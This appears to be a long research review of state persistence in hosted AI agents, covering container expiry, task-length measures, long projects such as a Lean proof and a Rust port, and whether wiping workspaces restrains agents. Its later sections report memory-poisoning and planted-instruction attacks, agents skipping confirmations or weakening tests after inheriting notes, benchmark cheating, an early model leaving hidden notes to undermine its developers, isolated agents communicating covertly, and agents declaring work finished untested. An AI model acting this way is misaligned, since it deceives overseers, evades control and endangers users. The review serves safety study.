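A missing variable is easy to notice because Python stops with an error. A stale variable, which still exists but no longer holds the value the model's code assumes, gives no warning. Suppose a user asks what sales would have been without Sundays, and the model removes the Sundays from its `sales` table. If it doesn't restore the table, every later answer that uses it will leave out Sundays too. Mao and colleagues list stale variables among the risks of their system and suggest resetting state selectively, but their longest conversations had only two user messages.

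In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned public data-analysis notebooks into 68 much longer tasks, with an average of 33 requests each, all in one persistent Python process. Each request is one turn, in which the agent can take up to 40 steps. Some requests change a definition for good, others change it for a single question, and others return to an earlier version. For example, one question in an analysis of Netflix films temporarily changes the cutoff for a long film.

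Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of five models, with 48% of requests correct. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 44% on requests that set up something new and 22% on those that returned to an earlier version. It also dropped by nearly 47 points between the first tenth of a task and the last. The largest category of failures was inherited errors, in which the agent handled the current request properly but started from a wrong earlier result. The agents also took fewer steps per request as the tasks went on, so they had fewer chances to catch old mistakes.

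The researchers then tested whether a reset would clear these errors. They reran GPT-5.4 on most of the tasks and wiped its variables and intermediate results once, at the 2nd, 4th, 6th or 15th request, but kept the conversation. Results improved slightly on tasks that had gone badly without a reset and got much worse on tasks that had gone well.

They interpret this as a reset clearing out errors when the state is bad and destroying useful work when it is good. That is plausible, but their method would produce part of this pattern by itself. They sorted the tasks by their scores in the run without a reset and measured the change from those same scores. Some of those scores were high or low partly by luck, and such scores tend to move back toward the average on a second attempt. A second run without a reset would have shown how much of the change was due to chance. The damage to successful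 tasks fits the other experiments better than the gain for weak ones, which was small.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command that restores the sandbox to an earlier checkpoint, so an agent that has broken something doesn't have to undo the damage by hand. In their case studies, this cut total time by up to 29%. The agents chose when to go back and which state to return to, but an agent whose container expires has neither choice.

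### Losing files and running programs

Few experiments wipe more than variables. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "execution state" to mean notes that an agent carries between requests, which are unrelated to containers.

Wu and colleagues come closest to testing expiry. They chose 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark that their model had completed in an uninterrupted run. They then made each run fail once, at a random point, and compared three ways to recover. In one version they replayed the recorded commands, and in the other the model carried on.

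| What the agent had after the failure | Tasks solved, replayed commands | Tasks solved, live model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it started the task again | 100% | 100% |
| The conversation | 6% | 28% |
| The conversation and the files | 48% | 34% |

Starting again always worked, but the median task took 1.55 times as long with the live model and 1.81 times as long with replayed commands. A failure at a random point wastes half the run on average, so one would expect a ratio of about 1.5.

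In the second row, the nearest equivalent to an expired container whose conversation survives, the live model solved only 28% of the tasks, fewer than an agent that remembered nothing. The conversation probably misled the model by referring to files, packages and programs that no longer existed, much as the sales transcript still mentioned `clean_sales.csv`. An agent with no memory redoes every step in the right order.

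With the files restored, 52% of the tasks still failed when commands were replayed, which suggests that about half of them depended on something held only in memory, such as a running server. *TenonAgent* leaves sandboxes running in such cases. The live model did worse than the replay, succeeding on 34% of tasks compared with 48%. According to Wu and colleagues, a model that detects missing state may try to repair it and disturb the environment further.

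Saving an agent's files and running programs prevents nearly all of the loss from a reset. Crab, a system by Wu and colleagues, checkpoints both when they change, and it recovered every task in their tests. Even with one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted ones. Checkpointing adds little time because more than 75% of turns, such as those that only read a file, leave nothing that needs saving.

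Dong and colleagues found that recovery by replay, in which the system reruns the earlier commands with no new decisions from the model, took 14.2 seconds. Of that, copying the files took about 0.6 seconds, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 6.4, and rerunning its earlier actions took 7.2. Two services that also restore memory took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. A 14-second wait is minor in an hour-long job, so the larger problem in Wu and colleagues' experiment was that the model failed to work out what it had lost.

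The experiment's tasks probably overstate how much an expired container would set back a well-designed application, because they rely heavily on the state of the machine and none of the recovery methods used notes or saved branches like those in the bug-fix example. Starting again also looks better here than it would in general, because the model had already shown that it could solve every task and everything it needed was available again at the start. An agent that depends on a user's uploaded file, or on the answer to a question it asked an hour ago, can't always start again by itself.

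## Did expiry ever limit long tasks?

In Wu and colleagues' crash test, an agent that lost everything could still finish by starting again, which took roughly 50% longer. With real hosted tools, an agent couldn't always get its inputs back, so starting again didn't always work. Expiry may have made some long tasks impossible, or only slower and more expensive. It may also have made no difference, if the agent failed for another reason before its container expired. The evidence points to different answers for 2023–24, 2025 and 2026.

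### Measured task lengths and session limits

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the most widely used measure of how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "50% time horizon", calculated as follows:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates.
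2. The model attempts each task six times, working over many steps in a task environment.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows the old and new estimates alongside the hosted limits from the same dates.

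| Model | Horizon, first series | Horizon, updated series | Limits on hosted workspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | ChatGPT: unpublished timeout |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | OpenAI Assistants API: 1 hour |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | Assistants API: 1 hour; Google: 30 seconds per run |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | From May, OpenAI: 20 minutes idle; Anthropic: 1 hour from creation |
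| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | OpenAI: 20 minutes idle |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | OpenAI: 20 minutes idle |

The horizon kept rising in 2026. Anthropic engineers Prabaker and Wilson (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

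At first sight, models outgrew a one-hour container in the spring of 2025. But METR counts the time a person would need, and it says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. If *H* is the horizon, *k* is how many times faster the agent works and *L* is the container's maximum lifetime, a task of that length outlasts the container only when

*H* / *k* > *L*.

METR doesn't publish a value for *k*. If *k* were 4, o3's 121 minutes would become about 30, GPT-5's 214 about 54 and Opus 4.5's 320 would become 80. A one-hour lifetime would then not have interrupted tasks at the horizon until around the end of 2025.

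The formula doesn't apply to an idle timeout, which depends on gaps in use. METR's tasks include no pauses for a person to read a draft, so a time horizon can't be used to estimate how often an idle timeout would interrupt the work.

An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. Prabaker and Wilson mention runs of about 30 hours with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon in METR's first series was 122 minutes. They don't name a benchmark, so how much those runs achieved is unclear.

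The horizons are also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the benchmark for having only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar work, even by accident.

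### 2023–24: the models failed first

METR tested GPT-4 without a hosted tool's session limits. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, the models in METR's first study had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers. METR now limits both time and tokens. GPT-4 still had only a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person between about four and nine minutes. Even with a longer-lived container, it would still have failed most hour-long tasks.

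Companies that tried to build agents for long tasks had the same experience. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was founded on the bet that agents should run in the cloud for hours, but that for its first year, roughly 2024, "the models weren't there yet". The article promotes Anthropic's newer models, but Cognition had a strong incentive to make long runs work and could choose its own machines, so workspace expiry probably wasn't the main obstacle.

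In *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, Lance Martin (2026), who works on agents at Anthropic, recalls that the models of 2024 could work for 10 to 20 minutes, which suited chat and code completion. Once models could work for about an hour, he helped to build agents that worked unattended. But they soon hit an error and came back, so delegating the work saved little supervision.

Time limits on a single run could also stop a task before the container expired. Google's early tool limited each run to 30 seconds, so a calculation that needed one uninterrupted minute would fail however long the container lasted.

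Expiry did cause trouble for people who worked with a model turn by turn. The model might take a minute to handle each request, but the time the user then spent reading the answer, thinking or travelling counted as idle. The ChatGPT user who kept uploading the same files in an airport was doing a long task made of short requests. Expiry slowed that work and used up the user's message allowance, but it did not make the work impossible, since the same user could have finished it in one sitting.

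### 2025: running out of context

By 2025 a model could often work long enough to fill its context window. Problems start before the window is full. Anthropic describes models as having a "finite attention budget", which means extra text makes it harder for them to use the relevant part. Engineers call this decline "context rot".

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Justin Young, 2025) examines jobs that need several context windows. The company ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with a one-line request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Anthropic's chat website. Compaction replaced old conversation with summaries, so in theory the agent could continue indefinitely.

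In practice, Claude failed in two main ways. Often the agent tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. It then began the next session with half-finished code and no explanation, and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, the agent would see that several features already worked and declare the job done. It also tended to mark features as finished without testing them properly.

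None of these failures came from a wiped container. The code was still there, but the new session started without information about how it had been produced or what remained to be done. An expired hosted container usually causes the opposite problem, in which the conversation survives and describes files that no longer exist.

Anthropic's solution was to let each session start with an empty context window and to put everything it needed to know in files. The first session used a special prompt to create four things:

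- `init.sh`, a script that starts the application
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what earlier sessions had done
- a Git repository with a first commit
- a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing

One entry on the list, for example, said that a user can open a new chat, type a question, press enter and see an answer. Every later session then followed the same routine:

1. Check which folder it is working in.
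2. Read the progress log and the recent Git history.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished feature.
4. Start the application and test that its basic functions still work.
5. Build the one chosen feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
6. Mark the feature as passing, commit the code with a clear description and update the progress log.

Step 4 kept a session from adding a new feature on top of a broken application. In step 6, the agent could change only the field that records whether a feature passes, and strongly worded instructions forbade it to delete or edit the tests. Anthropic chose JSON for the list because Claude was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

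Anthropic wrote that browser testing improved results dramatically, but it published no completion rates or comparison with a simpler setup. Claude missed some bugs because it couldn't see the browser's built-in pop-up alerts. Anthropic also left open whether the method would work outside web development, for instance in scientific research.

Each coding session with Anthropic's demonstration code can take 5 to 15 minutes, according to a copy of its instructions on PyPI, a public library of Python packages. Building 200 features at one session each would take 17 to 50 hours, but each session would fit well within the one-hour lifetime of Anthropic's first containers. A developer could have discarded the container after every feature, as long as something copied the repository out first and restored it for the next session.

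### Stopping early near the limit

Some models also ended their work before they ran out of context. In a follow-up post about building whole applications, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Engineers called this "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it, because the same conversation continued in shortened form. Clearing the context window and starting a new agent with a written handover worked but added cost, delay and complexity.

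The behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5. Anthropic dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic wrote in its account of Managed Agents that the resets had become "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson's talk dates the change one model later, to Opus 4.6, but both of Anthropic's written accounts date it to Opus 4.5, so the earlier date is more likely right.

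In 2025, changing only the model could remove a limit on long tasks. Sonnet 4.5 would have stopped early even in a container that never expired.

Long tasks could also fail for reasons other than expiry. Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. Working alone, it produced something that looked finished, but the game characters didn't respond to the keyboard. A harness with separate agents to plan, build and test produced a playable game. According to Prabaker and Wilson, that run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the first. The lone agent's files had survived, but it had never properly tried to play the game.

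Opus 4.6 later worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program without Anthropic splitting the job into pieces. The full run took about four hours and cost $124. The run's tester still found that the record button didn't capture any sound.

### Where expiry did get in the way

The best evidence that expiry could stop a task comes from background jobs in 2025. In the thread *Container Expiring (last_active_at < 60 sec) during o3 Deep Research Background Mode*, a developer reports that the containers for longer o3 research jobs expired partway through, despite regular polling.

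A research job can also reach an idle timeout in normal operation. The model might read web pages for 25 minutes before it writes any code, leaving the container idle. As a workaround, one contributor suggested running a separate program that finds the container's ID during the job and keeps uploading small files to it. A fault, rather than the published rule, probably caused the losses in the thread, but the developer still could not complete the task in that tool until OpenAI fixed the problem or the job became shorter.

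Pauses for human review are a more ordinary problem, and they grow as agents do more. slhck.info (2026), a software developer's blog, reported in July 2026 that coding agents could keep going for far longer than the author had expected a year earlier. The limit was still context, "both for the model and for me", because the developer has to understand the work too. A person who reviews an agent's changes the next morning leaves the container idle for perhaps 16 hours. OpenAI's 20-minute rule and Anthropic's original one-hour limit would both discard that workspace.

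The time lost to each expiry depends mostly on how long set-up takes. If a developer reviews a job eight times in a week and each review lasts longer than the timeout, the 13-minute set-up that one Codex user described would add 104 minutes to the job. A one-minute set-up script would add eight minutes.

Losing variables can do more damage, as in May and colleagues' packing puzzle. But they reset the variables after every turn, far more often than a 20-minute timeout would for an agent that keeps working.

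Some losses may also have gone unrecorded. A developer who knows that a container expires may never attempt a six-hour job in it, or may divide the job into 20-minute pieces from the start. Such tasks don't appear in forum complaints or lists of failures, so the small number of reports is weak evidence that expiry rarely mattered.

OpenAI planned in 2026 to buy Ona, whose persistent cloud environments it wanted for Codex, according to gonioai.pages.dev's *Anthropic reverses hidden Fable 5 safeguard that quietly throttled AI research* (2026). The stated purpose was to run agents for hours inside large companies. The plan suggests that persistence had value, but by then models could make use of those hours, so it is better evidence about 2026 than about 2023.

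In 2025, expiry caused some background jobs to fail and made interrupted work more expensive. But agents that kept their files still stopped early, lost track of what they were doing or delivered programs that didn't work, so longer container lifetimes alone would not have been enough.

### 2026: eleven days without an eleven-day container

Some AI projects in 2026 lasted for days, and accounts of them include many details about where the work was kept. In August, Claude agents used the Lean language to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents worked for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code.

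The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped working together effectively. Their code survived, and about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated text, came from those attempts. The agents lacked a shared record of what they had proved and what they still needed.

The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. Prove2Me stores mathematical statements in a graph, with links showing which statements depend on which. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the unit of work as a "card", which holds one statement and, once the platform accepts it, the proof. The work went roughly like this:

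1. An agent writes a statement that the project needs and posts it as a card.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written, which caught several false ones early.
3. An agent picks an unproved card from the graph and writes a proof.
4. The platform accepts the proof, and other agents can build on it.

The agents also kept a shared plan. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in it that one major part, a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur, would take another one to three weeks. They finished that part the same evening.

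The final proof used about 29,500 theorems. If 48 agents worked around the clock, each would have averaged one theorem every 26 minutes. A container that failed between two theorems would have lost very little work, since everything the other agents needed was on the platform. Anthropic's post doesn't give a lifetime for the containers.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes another 11-day project, in which Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig code was about 535,000 lines long. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, first talked with Claude for about three hours about how to translate common patterns, and Claude saved the conclusions in `PORTING.md`. A second file, `LIFETIMES.tsv`, recorded how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Every later agent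 worked from these two files.

Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with one another. One ran a Git command that sets aside uncommitted changes, another restored set-aside changes, and a third ran a command that discards them. Sumner couldn't give each agent its own copy of the code because the copies would have filled the disk. Instead, Sumner made four copies, assigned 16 agents to each, and banned any Git command that didn't commit one specific file.

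The agents made 6,502 commits in the 11 days, an average of one every two and a half minutes. (*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 6,755 over ten days.) They pushed their work as they went, so little of it existed only on the machine running them. For most of that time Sumner also monitored the output and had Claude correct the process when something went wrong. An unattended agent would have had to notice those problems itself.

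An Anthropic experiment in building a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run, also used many short sessions. TeamDay's *Anthropic* reports 16 agents, two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The average session therefore lasted at most 2.7 hours, even if every agent ran without a break. Willison describes a swarm of agents that made 29,684 commits in three weeks, about 1,400 a day, to an emulator of Amazon's cloud services.

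METR would not count every such project as one long task. For example, it treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The Fermat proof falls between one long task and many short ones, because its theorems depend on one another but many agents could still work on different theorems at once. An 11-day project can therefore consist of pieces that each fit inside a short-lived container.

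By 2026, expiry no longer made this kind of project impossible, as long as the work could be divided and the results stored elsewhere. It could still add cost when set-up was slow or a reviewer was away, and a long calculation that can't save its progress still needs a machine that stays up. The problems the Fermat and Bun teams reported were about coordination.

### Better models and longer-lived workspaces arrived together

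Comparing 2023 with 2026 can't show how much of the progress came from persistence. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the measured horizon rose from about two hours to about twelve. Over a similar period, Anthropic's maximum container lifetime rose from one hour to 30 days. Anthropic made million-token context windows generally available and added server-side compaction, according to Prabaker and Wilson. OpenAI now compacts long sessions automatically in its Agents API. A developer whose agent fails in early 2025 and succeeds in 2026 has usually changed the model, container lifetime, context window and compaction at once.

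METR runs its own test environments, so longer container lifetimes at OpenAI or Anthropic can't have directly caused the rise in the time horizons it measures. But the models' environment wasn't constant, because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model. Its estimates for GPT-4 also fell, to about three and a half minutes, when it moved to new testing software and a larger set of tasks. And a company may train its newer models to use files and notes well, in which case the durable workspace has contributed to the models' ability.

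Martin describes how Anthropic had different Claude models play the video game *Pokémon* with the same storage, a folder for notes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote notes of little use and made limited progress, while a later 4.6 model wrote more strategic ones and got further. In another test, the saved notes hurt performance. Claude had recorded its location wrongly, and it fell through the same trapdoor in all five runs that used those notes. When a separate process reviewed and corrected the notes between runs, Claude avoided the trapdoor.

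Separating the two effects would take an experiment that gives the same model the same tasks in containers with different lifetimes, then repeats the test with an older model. Some runs would need a pause long enough to trigger the timeout, and some would need a repository or notes stored outside the container. Wu and colleagues' crash test did part of this by varying what survived a failure, but they chose tasks their model had already completed, so the test can't show whether persistence lets a model finish work it otherwise could not.

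## Does wiping the workspace restrain an agent?

The agents behind the Fermat proof and the Bun translation could work for 11 days because they kept plans, proofs and code outside any one container. Someone who worries about AI systems pursuing goals of their own might see this as a reason to keep workspaces short-lived. The providers haven't defended expiry in this way, but the argument is easy to reconstruct:

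1. Pursuing a goal over days or weeks requires stored state: a record of the goal, the work so far and the next step.
2. A hosted model stores that state in its workspace.
3. Wiping the workspace removes the state.
4. A model whose workspace is always wiped therefore can't pursue anything for longer than a session, and it remains a tool that carries out requests.

The claim about where the state is stored is the weakest, but the others need qualifying too.

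### Does a goal need stored state?

Progress towards a goal depends on a record of earlier work. An agent halfway through a bug fix needs to know which ideas have already failed, and in Wu and colleagues' crash test an agent with no record had to start over.

An agent's goal can come from outside the workspace. A user can supply it again in every request, and Anthropic's Managed Agents service can run an agent on a fixed schedule, so one instruction could start a new session every morning. Training can also leave a model with a tendency, such as cutting corners to pass tests. Wiping the workspace would make that model lose its place in a task, but the tendency would return in the next session.

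Storage doesn't create a goal by itself, either. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether one session can pass a harmful aim to the next:

1. A writing agent gets standing instructions that give it a harmful aim, along with an ordinary task. It lacks the tool, permission or opportunity to act on the aim.
2. While doing the task, it can save notes to a memory that later sessions load.
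3. A later agent with normal instructions and an unrelated task starts with that memory. This time the harmful act is possible.

In one scenario, the writing agent's instructions lead it to treat a team's wiki folder as dangerous, but it can only read files, so it leaves a note. The later agent, whose job is to save some code changes, finds the folder and deletes the only copy of the team's operating guides.

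The researchers ran 20 such scenarios on 11 models. When the writing agent's instructions stated the harmful aim outright, the later agent carried it out in more than half of the runs. When the instructions described only what the writing agent cared about, the later agent did so in just under a fifth. When the instructions were neutral, no later agent pursued the harmful aim, although the writing agent could save any notes it liked. The researchers supplied the aim that the memory carried, and they searched for instructions that produced the behaviour, so the rates are evidence that the transfer is possible, not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

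In each of these scenarios the harmful act is a single tool call, so an agent with the right permission can complete it in one session, however soon the provider wipes the container afterwards.

### Where else the state can go

Transcripts, repositories, artifacts and memory folders all outlast the container, and each can bring earlier work into a new session.

A transcript can change an agent's later behaviour even if no files are kept. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw transcript of an earlier, harmless session and then a high-stakes task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in less than 1% of attempts without the transcript and in 10% to 60% with it, depending on the model and the type of task.

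A container that loads a repository gets whatever an agent committed to it. The `NOTES.md` file in the bug-fix example reached Tuesday's container because the agent had pushed it on Monday, and a harmful instruction in that file would have arrived the same way. Artifacts return less directly, because an application has to attach them. Files that Claude creates for download through Anthropic's code execution tool persist until someone deletes them, and an application that attaches last week's report to this week's container also brings back any instructions hidden in the report. Memory folders are designed to persist after the container is gone.

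Das and colleagues also removed the memory tool and let ordinary files persist between sessions. The earlier agent wrote its aim to a file in about three-quarters of sessions, and the later agent acted on it in about a tenth of runs. The success rate was lower than with the memory tool mainly because the later agent had to find and open the file, whereas the harness had loaded memory automatically. This result partly supports wiping, because an ephemeral container would have discarded those files and, without shared memory, the later agent would have had nothing to inherit.

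But an agent may find somewhere to write that nobody intended as storage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated left notes for one another on a shared internal service. After a repair cleared the notes in July 2026, agents started a new set within days.

### When the end of a session saves something

Ending a session can itself move information into lasting storage. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which content enters an agent's long-term memory:

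- Something the agent reads tells it to remember a fact, and it does.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything that seems relevant.
- The system summarises the conversation when the context window fills or the session ends, and stores the summary.
- The agent turns a job it has just finished into a reusable procedure.

The summaries matter most here because a summary written when the session closes may carry a claim from a web page the agent read in a temporary conversation into every later session. The summary may also omit that the claim came from a stranger's website. OpenAI's Agents SDK similarly writes its memory notes when a sandbox session closes. In such a system, shorter sessions could produce more notes that persist.

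### What wiping still achieves

A defender of wiping can accept all of this, because wiping has three benefits even when some of an agent's work is stored outside the workspace.

Wiping the workspace forces an agent to carry work forward through channels that people can inspect. If the container disappears every night, work survives only in pushed commits, saved outputs, memory or the transcript.

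| Where the state lives | Does wiping the container remove it? | How a person can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and running programs | Yes | With difficulty, and only while they are running |
| Files in the container | Yes | By looking before the container expires |
| Repository | No | Commits and pull requests |
| Artifacts | No | Opening the files |
| Transcript | No | Reading the log, if the operator keeps one |
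| Memory folder | No | Reading the notes and, at Anthropic, their change history |

The value of this depends on how well the inspection works. Das and colleagues had an AI auditor read every note before it entered memory, which cut the attack success rate roughly in half. The auditor, which saw only the text of each note, did well when a note was plainly harmful and much worse when it looked like an ordinary office policy. Human review might catch more, because a programmer reviewing a pull request usually knows the project and can ask why a change is there, but the researchers didn't test this.

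Wiping also removes leftovers that nobody recorded. The harness logs the commands an agent ran and the text they printed, but one command can change hundreds of files without printing anything. So a forgotten background program or an altered setting may not appear in any log. Someone cleaning a persistent workspace by hand has to know what to look for, whereas replacing the container removes everything.

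Passwords and access keys are common leftovers. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox reduces the problem, but a user's own files may still contain them. OpenAI tells users of its Agents SDK not to save secrets, local access tokens or automatically generated storage settings. Developers can mark sensitive items as ephemeral so that the SDK rebuilds them instead of saving them with the workspace, but this protects only the items they mark.

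Wiping the workspace gives each task a known starting state. If every container begins from the same recipe, a strange result must come from the recipe, the inputs, the model or chance. In a container that has already run 50 tasks, the result could also come from any of them. This matters most to people who test models, because leftovers can change what a test measures.

### Planted instructions

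The clearest danger of persistent state is that an outsider can put something into it. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document that a user later gives to an agent. If the agent follows the instruction at once, the damage may end with the session, but if it saves the instruction, that can affect later sessions in which the document is never opened.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested whether a planted rule could affect later sessions of the agent programs OpenClaw and Claude Code. The user first asked an ordinary question about a text, image or PDF that contained the rule. In a later session, the user asked for help with simulated email, a calendar, a shared document or a form, and the researchers checked whether the agent leaked private information. On average, OpenClaw saved the rule in 74% of trials and Claude Code in 67%. In the later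 sessions, OpenClaw acted on it 56% of the time and Claude Code 82%. The agents still answered more than 80% of the original questions correctly, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Huang and colleagues got these results by running Claude Code with two DeepSeek models and one Qwen model, not Anthropic's models. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions often stopped it from saving the rule but gave little protection once the rule was in memory.

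For a planted memory to work, the system has to save it, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately in *Hidden in Memory*. The table shows their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as how it handles files, when the user's later request was on a related subject.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
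|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% |

The models differed most at the saving step. Once a memory was saved, even the most resistant model used it in more than half of the related tasks. The whole attack succeeded at most 5% of the time when requests were on an unrelated subject, so a planted memory can go unused until a user raises a related one.

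The surrounding software also matters. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer planted memories when the researchers ran it in software modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. In a separate test on the real ChatGPT and Claude websites, 24 of 25 attacks planted their memory on each site, including with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so this doesn't contradict the low figure in the table, but it shows that ordinary products are vulnerable too.

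Dash and colleagues tested six types of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Across all six, planted content entered memory about 50% of the time and affected a later session about 41% of the time. Agents that saved and consulted memories more readily were easier to attack.

All three studies planted instructions in memory, which wiping a container does not affect. A wipe does remove instructions an attacker hid in the container's files, unless something copies them out first.

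Clearing memory can also make an agent more vulnerable. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes tests of whether false records in memory could make a model use the wrong patient's ID. When the researchers cleared a Llama model's memory between attacks, it used the wrong ID 53% of the time. When the memory began with correct examples and kept growing, the model never used the wrong ID, even though the false records were still stored. The correct records apparently outweighed the false ones. The task was narrow, and the other model tested, GPT-4o mini, is old and small, so the result may not hold for current agents.

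### Harmless work, harmful leftovers

Persistent state can cause problems even without an attacker. Liang and colleagues had agents do 20 routine coding tasks, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user said it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the task and wrote a note for later sessions.

The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Each task included a reason to stop, which the agent would find if it looked or asked. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of attempts, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%.

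An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the permission the user had given. One read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", and listed deletions as an example. But the breadth of a note didn't reliably predict how often it led to unsafe actions, so checking notes for overbroad wording wouldn't be enough. The transcripts caused less harm than the notes in most comparisons, perhaps because they kept the original context, but they caused as much harm on some tasks that involved processing a batch of items.

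In another experiment, agents correctly repaired outdated software tests and wrote notes about it. Later they encountered correct tests that had caught real defects, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. When they had the notes, they tended to change the test so that it no longer revealed the defect.

Notes that carry over between tasks can distort a formal evaluation. ImpossibleBench is a benchmark whose tests contradict the written task, so a model can pass them only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without the notes and 74% with them, while Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed. An evaluator who let the notes carry over would report a very different score for the same Opus 4.8 model. Similarly, the Llama model in the patient-ID test would look vulnerable or immune depending on whether the tester cleared its memory.

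Unlike a stale variable, which usually misleads only the session that holds it, a note can affect any later session that loads it.

### Do models leave notes for later sessions unasked?

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025. It found instances of the model "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on the Claude 4 models' abilities and risks. The test instructions invited that kind of reasoning, and Apollo judged that the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. The finding shows that an early model could come up with the idea, but not that the released model did so in ordinary use.

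The results for newer models cover related behaviour rather than hidden notes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would sabotage safety research unprompted, and found no examples.

Meanwhile, agents' notes to themselves have become a product feature. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes across context windows in Codex so that it doesn't lose details when compaction shortens the conversation. An inspector therefore can't treat a note as suspicious just because it exists. Das and colleagues solved this problem in their experiment by comparing each note with those that an agent with neutral instructions wrote during the same task. A company with thousands of agents would rarely have such a comparison available.

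### What persistence costs in privacy

A provider has to keep a customer's data to restore their workspace. Anthropic's 30-day containers can therefore hold data, including intermediate results, for much longer than OpenAI's, which expire after 20 idle minutes. Files that Claude produces for download have no time limit.

Managed Agents stores even more. It keeps the conversation history, sandbox state and outputs on Anthropic's servers. Transcripts persist until the customer deletes them, even if the customer runs the sandbox on its own machines, so the service isn't eligible for Zero Data Retention. For this service, Anthropic also won't sign the contract that American health privacy law requires before a supplier handles patient records for a hospital.

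An ephemeral container doesn't always avoid data retention, because a company may set separate retention rules for a model. thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to accept a 30-day retention policy to use Fable 5.

Deleting workspaces quickly also makes harmful actions harder to investigate. If an agent does something harmful on Tuesday and nobody notices until Friday, investigators need Tuesday's files and logs. A provider that deletes everything after 20 minutes protects the customer's privacy but destroys the evidence. As a compromise, the provider can keep the harness's log and delete the container, but the log contains whatever the agent printed, which may include private data.

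### Partial resets

Developers can also reset or protect part of an agent's state.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
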